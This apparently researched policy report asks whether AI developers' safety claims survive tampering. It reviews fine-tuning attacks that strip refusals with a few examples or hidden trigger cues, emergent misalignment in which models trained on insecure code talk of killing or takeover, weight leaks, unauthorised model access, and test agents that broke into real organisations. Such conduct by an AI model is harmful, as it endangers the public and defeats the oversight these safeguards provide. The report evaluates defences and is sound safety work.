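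Hacking may be the hardest case for filtering training data. The knowledge used to attack a system overlaps heavily with the knowledge used to defend it, and Casper and colleagues list how to separate the two as an open question. A developer might keep most virology out of a general assistant's training data with a tolerable loss of usefulness, but a programming assistant trained without material on software flaws would be hard to sell. Such filtering may not be an option for GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5, which their makers restricted largely because of hacking.

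O'Brien and colleagues used small models that were not competitive even for their size and had not been trained as chatbots. They tested knowledge of only one subject, with multiple-choice questions, and a better attack might have recovered more of it. Their experiment shows that ignorance can last much longer than refusal, but not that a developer could produce the same ignorance in a model hundreds of times larger.

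### Why durable defences have failed outside tests

Researchers who design safeguards to resist tampering often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of malicious training. Casper and colleagues write that when other teams test these kinds of safeguards, the best of those added after pretraining last only several hundred steps. A developer that relied on the designers' figures could overestimate a safeguard's resistance by a factor of ten or more.

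In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built a common test for comparing models and defences directly. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, none with more than about 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of one Llama model with defences added by other researchers. They tampered with each model in nine ways, from ordinary training on harmless data to deliberate attempts to remove its safeguards, and for each way they tried 40 combinations of settings to find the most damaging one.

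They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They also required the altered model to keep at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test. Without this rule, some attacks produced models that agreed to everything but were not much use, including a Qwen model whose general score fell from 59% to 18%.

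Under these rules, every model rose above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Only one of the five defended models had a noticeably lower worst result, by 0.12, and its defence had reduced the model's general score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to three models. On the two chat-trained models, four of the defences left the average harm from malicious tampering within 0.04 of the level without any defence. Two others destroyed most of the Llama models' general ability and still failed to prevent harmful answers.

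An experiment by Hossain and colleagues helps explain why published claims differ from outside tests. They weakened an attack by limiting it to 64 steps and using mostly harmless data, then adjusted a defence called Booster to withstand it. On one Qwen model, the harm score after the weak attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, neither Booster nor a second defence adjusted in the same way kept the score below 0.82 on any of the three models. Someone who had seen only the weak attack could honestly have reported that Booster nearly solved the problem.

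The designer of a defence usually chooses the attacks as well, and often trains the model against a narrow set of them. An outsider can try different attacks or change the settings. Step counts can also mislead, because a thousand steps with badly chosen settings may do less damage than a hundred with good ones. Anyone claiming that M resists 5,000 steps of tampering should therefore name the attacks and say who chose the settings. The claim would be more convincing if someone other than the designer had run the attacks.

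In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues studied only defences meant to make models refuse, so their results don't show that filtering training data fails under the same attacks. The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* suggest filtering would do better, but O'Brien and colleagues chose the attacks themselves. They ran more training than the earlier studies they reviewed and released their models for others to attack. Outside teams would still need to attack those models before filtering had a test record comparable to that of refusal defences.

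### Locks on the weights file

If safeguards inside the model are so fragile, a developer might try to make a stolen model file useless. One proposal is hardware locking, which ties a model to particular secure processors so that it will not run on others. Another is homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. The developer would release only an encrypted model, and only the developer could prepare inputs for it, so every user would still need the developer's cooperation.

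Homomorphic encryption or hardware locking would bring custody closer to being a fail-closed condition, but nobody has demonstrated either on frontier models. Casper and colleagues report that current homomorphic encryption systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than gpt-oss-120b. Hardware locking needs specialised equipment, and they are unsure whether it could be practical. They discuss both as ways to release a model in stages, so a developer would also have to show that the protection holds against a thief with plenty of time and physical possession of the machine.

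Casper and colleagues also describe splitting a model, with some of its layers on the user's device and the rest on the developer's servers. An attacker who stole only the user's part would have an incomplete model, but may be able to reconstruct the missing part from its behaviour. Researchers do not yet understand how the difficulty of doing so grows with the size of the model or the share that stays hidden.

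### From open models to a stolen frontier model

None of these experiments used stolen weights, and none of the models was as capable as Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra. M's developer has to judge how far the results apply to M, since the models differ in size and a thief would have different hardware, skills and data from the researchers.

Developers have little reason to expect larger models to be harder to alter. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the safety gap widened as models grew, up to 405 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues made a few preliminary attacks on only two larger models, and neither was clearly harder to alter than its smaller counterpart. After one attack, a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.93 for harm, compared with 0.83 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a smaller Qwen. In a different attack, the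 two Qwen models scored about the same.

A developer could object that closed frontier models receive better safety training than Llama or Qwen. The best available answer is the study of gpt-oss, because OpenAI trained that model with its 2025 safety methods and its own staff still reduced the refusals to almost nothing. Newer methods may be stronger, but a developer that wants credit for them would need to publish the results of similar attacks.

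Hardware is a bigger obstacle. Dombrowski and colleagues could not use their own toolkit to remove the safeguards from the 405-billion-parameter Llama on eight Nvidia H100 processors. They had to compress the model and write separate software, and even then they could apply only one of their two methods. A thief might also get M in a format that works only with the developer's internal software, while open-weight models usually come in a standard format with instructions. The experiments don't account for any delay this would cause.

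The need for hardware and skill would stop many people who came across a leaked file, but it probably wouldn't stop those most able to steal one. A state that could get through a frontier developer's security could also find processors and engineers. The attacker Wallace and colleagues imagine, with a budget of perhaps millions of dollars, is closer to such a state than to an ordinary user of open models. Only one person needs the skill to alter a model, because, as Tse and colleagues note, that person can pass the altered version to many others, who need only the means to run it or access to someone else's machine.

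The data an attacker needs depends on what knowledge the model already contains. Restoring knowledge that a developer has filtered out may take expensive, specialised text, and the researchers got their results with a harmless substitute for it. A government weapons programme might have much better material, but it might also need M's help less, since it would already employ people who understood that material. But if a model contains the knowledge and merely refuses to use it, an attacker doesn't have to supply it. The training data would then matter much less, and its cost would provide much less of the protection that O'Brien and colleagues hoped for.

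The conclusion about gpt-oss is the hardest to extend to a stolen frontier model. Wallace and colleagues found that expert training could not make a model of that strength dangerous. In hacking, the training failed because the model lacked general skill at long tasks, which the frontier models of 2026 have. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 without safeguards showed that it already had abilities a thief would not need to add.

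The results on refusals carry over better to other models, because they held for every model family the researchers tested and did not weaken as the models grew. In the earlier formula, they affect the estimate of risk outside the scope (5% in the invented example), but not the estimate of the chance that the weights escape. If only refusals stop M from helping with X, the developer should estimate the risk outside the scope as if a competent thief had already removed them. It can test a version that does not refuse, as Anthropic did for most of its weapons-related tests with human participants, and should give that version whatever documents and further training the expected thief could provide.

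The developer can reasonably claim more if it has kept the relevant knowledge out of M. Clause 10 of M's statement might then read: "We filtered material about task X from the training data. Outside testers trained a copy for 10,000 steps on text that we believe is better than most attackers could obtain, and it still gave no meaningful help until they also supplied the right documents." A reader could learn from this what a thief would have to supply, which a list of M's refusals would not show.

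## Experiments on fine-tuning while the developer keeps the weights

When a customer trains M through the developer's own service, the developer keeps the weights and can keep running the filters, but the condition on further training is no longer met. Most customers want to train M on their products and writing style, though a few may want to remove its refusals.

### How a fine-tuning service works

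OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes the process. The customer writes and uploads examples, each with a user's message and the answer the model should give. OpenAI trains a copy of the chosen model on them, which can take minutes or hours, and keeps the new weights. The customer receives a name for the new model and sends requests to the model as before. Ten examples are enough to start training, though OpenAI recommends beginning with 50.

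Besides running its usual filters and account checks, the host can screen the training data and test the new model before anyone uses it. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes both steps for several OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. The training job fails if the data contains harmful content above a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and blocks its release if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds. Both checks look for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Weapons and hacking are not on the list, so a pass would be weak evidence about a task like X.

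According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. It also sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk, warns organisations that repeatedly send dangerous ones, and cuts off their access if they continue, usually after seven days. Customers can attach an identifier to each user so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. However, OpenAI does not describe sorting requests this way for the models it lists for supervised fine-tuning, which belong to the older GPT-4.1 family.

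### How little training it took in 2023

When OpenAI offered fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it was already screening customers' training data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's ordinary service to test whether a customer could still undo the model's safety training. They ran the same experiments on Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model.

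To measure the damage, the researchers wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
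| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with nothing openly harmful in them | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a similar collection | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting figures vary because the researchers used different standing instructions with each dataset.

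Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made the model more willing to help with harm in general, as shown by test requests that did not overlap with the training examples. The model remained competent at ordinary tasks.

The results for Alpaca and Dolly matter more for most businesses, because nobody designed those datasets to do damage. Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may partly erase the model's safety training, or that training it to be helpful may weaken its tendency to refuse. On Llama, training with larger adjustments to the weights and smaller batches of examples generally made the loss of safety worse. In both models, the loss was greater for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for most others.

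Qi and colleagues measured whether a model would give inappropriate answers, and they acknowledge that they did not judge how much harm somebody could do with those answers.

### What screening caught

As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's screening flagged none of their training data. They separately ran the 100 openly harmful examples through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, using their own marking instructions, flagged all 100, so a much better screen was possible at the time. But GPT-4 and the other tools passed all ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful, and no screen could reject data like Alpaca without turning away ordinary customers.

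Testing the finished model avoids that problem, because the tester doesn't need to know which examples did the damage. It should catch most accidental losses, since a customer acting in good faith has no reason to hide anything, but a hostile customer can try to hide the change. Qi and colleagues trained a version that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests in a normal test, and to 63.3% when the requests included a cue that only the attacker would know. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) still cites harmless-looking data and hidden cues as reasons to worry about current checks.

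The host can also add examples of refusals to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 1,000 to the Alpaca dataset lowered it from 31.8% to 22.1%. Neither addition returned the rate to its level before fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing, and warned readers that new protections might prevent others from repeating the experiments. Microsoft and OpenAI now say they test both the training data and the finished model, but their descriptions don't include how much harmful training gets past the tests. The tests can also change without notice. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a dataset had once produced a model that passed, but now produced one that failed with the same settings.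 Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again.

OpenAI has since begun closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, on the schedule in its *Deprecations* notice. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, and those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI gives no reason in the notice, so the closure isn't evidence that the company found its screening inadequate.

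### When narrow training changes unrelated behaviour

Qi and colleagues tested whether a model would obey harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuned models expressed harmful ideas that nobody had asked for. They called this emergent misalignment.

Researchers trained models on examples in which users asked for programming help and received insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards, GPT-4o sometimes talked about killing people or taking over the world when asked about something unrelated to programming. The rate was about 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

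*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original controls. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so programming practice was not the cause. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching did not change in this way either, which suggests that the flaws alone were not the cause. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model.

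Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, using 5,400 training examples. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences for the models to complete, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code finished it with "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

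The researchers compared each model's insecure version with its secure version, because any fine-tuning can lower the score a little. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. They trained each version of the open-weight models twice, from different random starting points.

| Model | Parameters | Points lost to insecure code, in two runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 and 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 and 1.21 |
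| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) and 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) and 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) and 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No reliable effect |

Emergent misalignment occurs in some models but far from all, and larger models seem more prone to it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after the same training in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters each. This is bad news for a developer hosting a large model, but a consistent effect in two open-weight models is weak evidence for a general rule about size.

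Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models had learned, on average, 93% of the insecure-coding task before the wider change appeared. Because a host controls the training, it could therefore prevent most of that change for its customers by stopping early. But with adversarial prompts, the Qwen3-235B model that had stopped early behaved about as badly as the fully trained one. Starting with a better-behaved model may not be enough either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which the effect appeared even in the model with the least misalignment beforehand.

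An ordinary safety test can also miss misalignment caused by fine-tuning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, GPT-4o again looked fine on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked for them in the form of code. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations did not fully remove this kind of behaviour from models trained on insecure code.

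Dubiński and colleagues trained the recipe models through OpenAI's service, using data that included deliberately poisoned recipes. The data apparently passed OpenAI's checks, though the company may have made an exception for research. If it didn't, the checks missed material that a careful human reader would probably have questioned.

### What ordinary specialist training does

Few companies would knowingly train a model on poisonous recipes or insecure code. Recent studies of ordinary specialist training mostly concern medicine, and they often find that it weakens safeguards. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests models in Japanese medical conversations where the user keeps pushing for something harmful. Medical training lowered the safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for a 32-billion-parameter one. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports weaker refusals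 in a small Llama model after training on medical questions or on general instructions.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they came from, as controllers for a robot that looks after patients. One medical family was consistently safer than its starting models, three were less safe, and medical fine-tuning had no significant safety benefit overall. The makers of the safer family may have taken more care or been luckier with their data.

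All of these experiments used open-weight models, so they show what training does to the weights without a host's checks. The models are also small compared with a frontier model. The tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, now three years old, remain the most direct evidence here on harmless training through a large company's hosted service.

### A bank fine-tunes M

Suppose a bank fine-tunes M on several thousand of its support transcripts and puts the result in its mobile app. Clause 2 of M's statement excludes fine-tuned versions, so the developer has made no safety claim about the bank's version. Some of the evidence still applies, and the developer can use it to write a new statement.

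The developer still has custody of the weights, though it now has a second set to protect. The transcripts contain nothing about task X, so the training is unlikely to have made the model better at it. The warning in clause 10, that M might give meaningful help without its filters, still applies.

The bank's version may be more willing to answer, however. Support staff help with nearly everything people ask, so the transcripts contain plenty of practice at helping and little at refusing. If the filters haven't changed, they now have more work to do:

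share of harmful requests that succeed = share the model answers × share of those answers the filters miss.

Suppose that the filters miss 5% of harmful answers, an invented figure, and that fine-tuning raises the share of harmful requests the model answers from 5.5% to 31.8%, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo with Alpaca. The share of harmful requests that succeed then rises nearly sixfold, from about 0.28% (5.5% × 5%) to about 1.6% (31.8% × 5%), even though the filters work as well as before. The filters could also miss more than 5% if the bank's version phrases its answers in ways they weren't built to recognise.

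The condition on users is also in doubt. Clause 3 requires the developer to have checked each user's identity and purpose, but the developer has checked only the bank. The bank knows who its customers are but has never asked what they intend to do with a language model. This would be a problem even if the bank had used M without fine-tuning.

| Part of M's statement | Status for the bank's version | Test |
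|---|---|---|
| Custody of the weights | Still holds, for a second file too | Check who can read or copy the new weights |
| Filters on all traffic | Holds if the app uses the same route | Send requests that the filters should block through the app |
| Approved users | Does not hold as written | Check how the bank identifies and blocks individual customers |
| Ability to help with X | Probably unchanged | Repeat part of the original ability test with the filters off |
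| Refusal of requests about X | Unknown | Give both versions the same harmful requests with the filters off |
| Behaviour on unrelated subjects | Unknown | Ask open questions, both plainly and in the style of a support chat |
| Safety in banking | Outside the original claim | Test requests about fraud, stolen accounts and money laundering |

The banking tests are needed because a general test can miss dangers specific to an industry, and because fraud was one of the areas where Qi and colleagues saw refusals weaken most. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) measures general and specialist safety separately for this kind of model, and includes 142 harmful requests about finance.

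Even if a model gave no harmful answers to 142 test requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. For n independent trials with no harmful answers, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, so 330 requests would lower it to about 0.9%. These limits assume that the test requests are typical of what users will ask. The result also applies only to one round of training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines 150 fine-tuned versions of two models to see whether safety results hold up when details such as the random starting point change. If the bank retrains the model every few months, it needs to repeat the test each time.

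The support-chat questions test for the problem Dubiński and colleagues found. Suppose staff hid fees or talked people into unsuitable loans in a small share of the transcripts. The model might then behave well on standard questions but badly in conversations that resemble the transcripts, which are the kind the bank's customers will have. Dubiński and colleagues used deliberately harmful examples, so ordinary staff misconduct might have a much weaker effect, but the test is still worth running because it takes little effort.

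Neither company can run all of these tests alone. Only the developer can turn off the filters, and the bank knows far more than the developer about fraud and about its own transcripts. The contract should specify who runs each test, regardless of which company is legally responsible for the modified model.

### Does restricting weights miss the real weakness?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) uses results from hosted services to argue against keeping weights private. Gomes cites Qi and colleagues, who trained away a closed model's safeguards through its developer's own service. The usual case for restricting weights is that people who download a model can do the same. In Gomes's view, any model that people can fine-tune has this weakness, including most commercial ones, so restricting weights blocks only one way of removing safeguards.

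Stanford HAI, a research institute that took part in the 2023 study, makes a similar but more limited claim in a policy brief. The institute concludes that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

Gomes adds that restricting open weights has drawbacks. Many countries lack the hardware to train advanced models, and open weights let them run and adapt one without depending on a foreign company. If rich countries restrict those weights without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and private copies, where nobody can supervise them. One piece of evidence is a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden public AI tools. Many such tools are hosted services, though, so the survey doesn't show that restricting weights drives people to unsupervised copies.

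Toh and Jain accept that customers can remove a closed model's protections through fine-tuning, but say that the provider can detect the attack and revoke access, and can do neither once the model has been downloaded. They also say that the attack is far cheaper when the weights are public. The figures they cite don't support this, since removing the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama cost up to $200, while Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service.

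The evidence for detection is mixed. OpenAI's screening missed openly harmful data in 2023 and apparently let poisoned recipes through more recently. Hosts have a better chance of detection once the model is in use, because a customer who has hidden a change from the tests must still send requests through the host's computers to benefit from it. A filter on the model's answers can work without the host knowing the secret cue. But outsiders can't judge from what providers publish how often such filters catch fine-tuned models in practice.

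The case for withdrawal is much stronger, because a host can delete a fine-tuned model or close the customer's account. OpenAI is now ending new fine-tuning jobs for everyone on its self-serve platform. That change also makes the claim about "most commercial" models less certain.

Gomes proposes building controls into AI chips so that they keep signed records of training runs above a certain size. But Gomes also stresses that removing safeguards takes very little computing power, so many of the most worrying runs would be too small to be recorded. A host that runs the fine-tuning, by contrast, can refuse a job of any size, even one with only ten examples.

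Gomes is right that keeping the weights doesn't by itself preserve a model's refusals. Custody is still useful because the host can filter a badly fine-tuned model and shut it down. M's developer can also avoid most of the problem by offering fine-tuning only on weaker models. The GPT-4.1 models on OpenAI's list date from April 2025, and the list does not include GPT-6 Astra.

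## The record of leaks, unauthorised access and distillation

Each condition in M's statement has failed for at least one real model. In the best-documented cases, someone who already had permission to hold a file or use a service gave other people access to it, and nobody had to break into a leading developer.

### Weights that leaked from approved holders

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan, which let anyone get the models. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get round its approval process, but defended its way of releasing the models. It also sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta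 to ask how it had assessed the risks.

Meta restricted who could use LLaMA, but it never had custody in the sense of M's statement, because it gave copies to outsiders and relied on them not to share the files. A claim containing M's clause 3 would have lapsed when Meta sent out the first file, a week before the link appeared.

Meta had not claimed that LLaMA was harmless, so the leak did not refute such a claim. Meta had warned in the model card that LLaMA could produce toxic or false text, since it had not been trained on human feedback, and that nobody should build a product on it without assessing the risks further. LLaMA also had no refusal behaviour that someone with a leaked copy could remove. The leak mainly showed that vetting who receives a file does little to control where the file goes next. Five months later, Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

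A model from the French company Mistral leaked in a similar way. In late January 2024, an anonymous account uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, and users noticed that it answered much like Mistral's models. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly.

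The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace where a copy came from. The watermark did not stop the file from running, and other people soon converted the model back into a format they could train and merged it with other models. Mistral also benefited from the leak being public. If the customer's employee had sold the file privately, Mistral might never have known about it.

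### No confirmed theft of frontier weights

As of mid-November 2026, there was no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights from 2025 or 2026. The nearest case concerns Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains open-weight models for more than 10,000 business customers.

Fireworks discovered an intrusion on 6 October 2026. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that the company at first said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. Fireworks corrected this on 9 November. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes it as saying the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Secrets are passwords and keys that let programs use other services. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques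 pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports that the intruders viewed the weights of unfinished models.

Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators attributed the first intrusion at Fireworks to a well-known criminal group that was after money. A second intrusion followed on 23 and 24 October, through another company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Clubic reported that the security company Wiz counted at least nine AI development platforms, including Fireworks, that reported break-ins that month.

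Nobody has said that a leading developer's frontier model was among the files. The case is still relevant to M, because a customer's fine-tuned version may be held by a company with weaker security than the original developer. It also shows how long a wrong assurance can stand, since Fireworks' customers could read for about a month that there was no evidence of access to their models. That statement was apparently accurate about what the company had found, but misleading about what had happened.

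The lack of a confirmed frontier model theft is only weak evidence that the risk is low, even if no theft went undetected. Suppose five companies count as leading developers, which makes about ten company-years in 2025 and 2026. If every company-year carried the same independent chance of a theft, and every theft became public, ten company-years without one would put the 95% upper limit on that chance at 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26% a year. Ruling out a chance above the 3% assumed for M, at the same confidence level, would take about 98 company-years without a theft.

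The record is too short to rule out a chance of 26%, but it isn't evidence that the true chance is anywhere near that high. If half of all thefts stayed secret, the upper limit would double to about 52%. The secret share may be more than half, because advanced intrusions can go undetected for a long time, according to RAND.

### Unapproved users of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected partners. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using it without authorisation since the day of the announcement. The group's members swap information about unreleased AI models in a private Discord channel, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

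Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through an outside vendor's environment. At that point, it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models, but this claim rests on the source's word.

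The group reportedly used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and not for attacks. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access when the story came out. Anthropic was still investigating and did not say in its statement whether it had shut the group out.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people using the model, and nothing in the article suggests that they obtained the weights, so its headline overstates what happened. The difference between using the model and having its weights matters for Anthropic's safety claims because Anthropic can still cut off people who have only a login.

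The incident contradicts the statement that only selected partners could use Mythos Preview. It also weakens Anthropic's claim about known chemical and biological weapons, which rested partly on access controls. That claim also relied on classifiers, but it isn't publicly known whether they were screening the group's requests. The claim about novel weapons is unaffected, because Anthropic expected it to hold even if everyone could use the model. Anthropic's analysis of misalignment left out harm that depends on use by outsiders, and that omission now seems slightly harder to justify.

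Anthropic had withheld the model because of its hacking ability, and the unauthorised access did the most damage to the plan for managing that risk. The plan was to give defenders a head start, but the group got the model at the same time they did. Anthropic was lucky that the group apparently had no wish to attack anyone, since the safeguards had nothing to do with that.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought the unauthorised access was "bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to the model. The Next Web counts about a dozen launch partners and around 40 other organisations. As an illustration with invented figures, if 2,000 people can use a model and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about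 86%. Vetting the organisations is therefore not enough if a developer doesn't also control how many individuals have access.

Lindner also concluded that if a group of hobbyists could get in, China must already have done so. It is reasonable to expect a state to try harder than a Discord group, but the conclusion is a guess because nobody has produced evidence that a state has got in.

Carpenter and Liu's complaint about fuzzy boundaries is relevant to the vendor's part in the case. Anthropic distinguished its core systems from the vendor's environment, which is a sensible way to describe how far an intrusion went. But people who read that only selected partners had access would probably have assumed that the restriction applied to every route, including through a contractor.

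### Stolen accounts and resold access

Unlike the Mythos group, which wanted to see an unreleased model, criminals more often want free use of an ordinary one, and they get it by taking over a paying customer's account. Google's security researchers call this "LLMjacking". According to Greig, fraudulent charges in the cases they investigated in 2026 could exceed $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations reached $1 million before anybody cut off access. Some groups specialise in obtaining accounts and pass them to others, who resell the access.

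In October, intruders also took keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services from an old system at OpenCode, which makes a programming assistant. Developers had stored the keys there so the assistant would work, and several received bills for requests they had not made, Clubic reports.

If a stranger uses a stolen password, the developer can close the account, but only once it notices the theft. A developer whose safety claim depends on vetted users should therefore state how quickly it would notice. The first sign may be a large bill, but someone who only wanted help with task X might need just a few dozen requests, which would barely change the bill.

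### Models under test

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July reached some internal datasets and credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Anthropic then reviewed its own hacking tests and found that its models had broken into three real organisations, as thezvi recounts in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. The models were running with reduced safeguards in conditions that did not reflect normal production, as OpenAI said of its own tests in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). These incidents therefore fell outside the deployments that the system cards described.

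### The spread of altered models

Hobbyists as well as researchers now remove refusals from models. They often upload the modified models to Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

According to a report carried by the American public radio station WYSU (2026), the site had about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by the end of May 2026. In July, the news publication Transformer counted more than 6,500 models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", the last of which is named after a tool for altering models. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) summarises Transformer's findings for readers in Taiwan. CBS News later found more than 8,000 results for "abliterated" alone.

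The counts use different labels and search methods, so the growth between May and July is hard to judge. The tenfold rise since 2024 is too large for differences in counting to explain. But the counts are of uploads, and one popular model can account for many uploads in several sizes and compressed formats. They don't measure how many people use the models.

Counting labels also misses uncensored models whose names don't identify them as such. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use uncensored models, describes Nous-Capybara, a model built on Mistral-7B and trained partly on data from which examples of refusals had been deliberately removed. Mistral-7B had no refusal safeguards to begin with, so Nous-Capybara probably seldom refuses requests. To find similar models, the researchers mapped how models on Hugging Face are related through copying, fine-tuning, merging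 and shared training data, then used a few known cases to predict which of the rest were uncensored.

Hugging Face's rules forbid models meant for damaging systems, accessing them without permission or producing malicious code. In early October the site removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. According to 何, the same uploader's other altered models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another uploader claimed to have tested a version that writes ransomware.

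A rule that bans models by purpose is easy to apply when the uploader states a harmful purpose, but much harder when the model is described only as unrestricted, even if its weights can do the same things. Removing a model's page also leaves every downloaded copy in place.

The uploaders' own figures deserve some doubt because they are advertising a low refusal rate. Anthropic's tests are better evidence. GLM-5.3 reportedly produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of Anthropic's attempts, and complied with every harmful request in the test once its safeguards were removed. This agrees with experiments on smaller models, where removing refusals left most of the ability in place. Anthropic competes with the makers of open-weight models, so a replication by someone without a stake would be useful.

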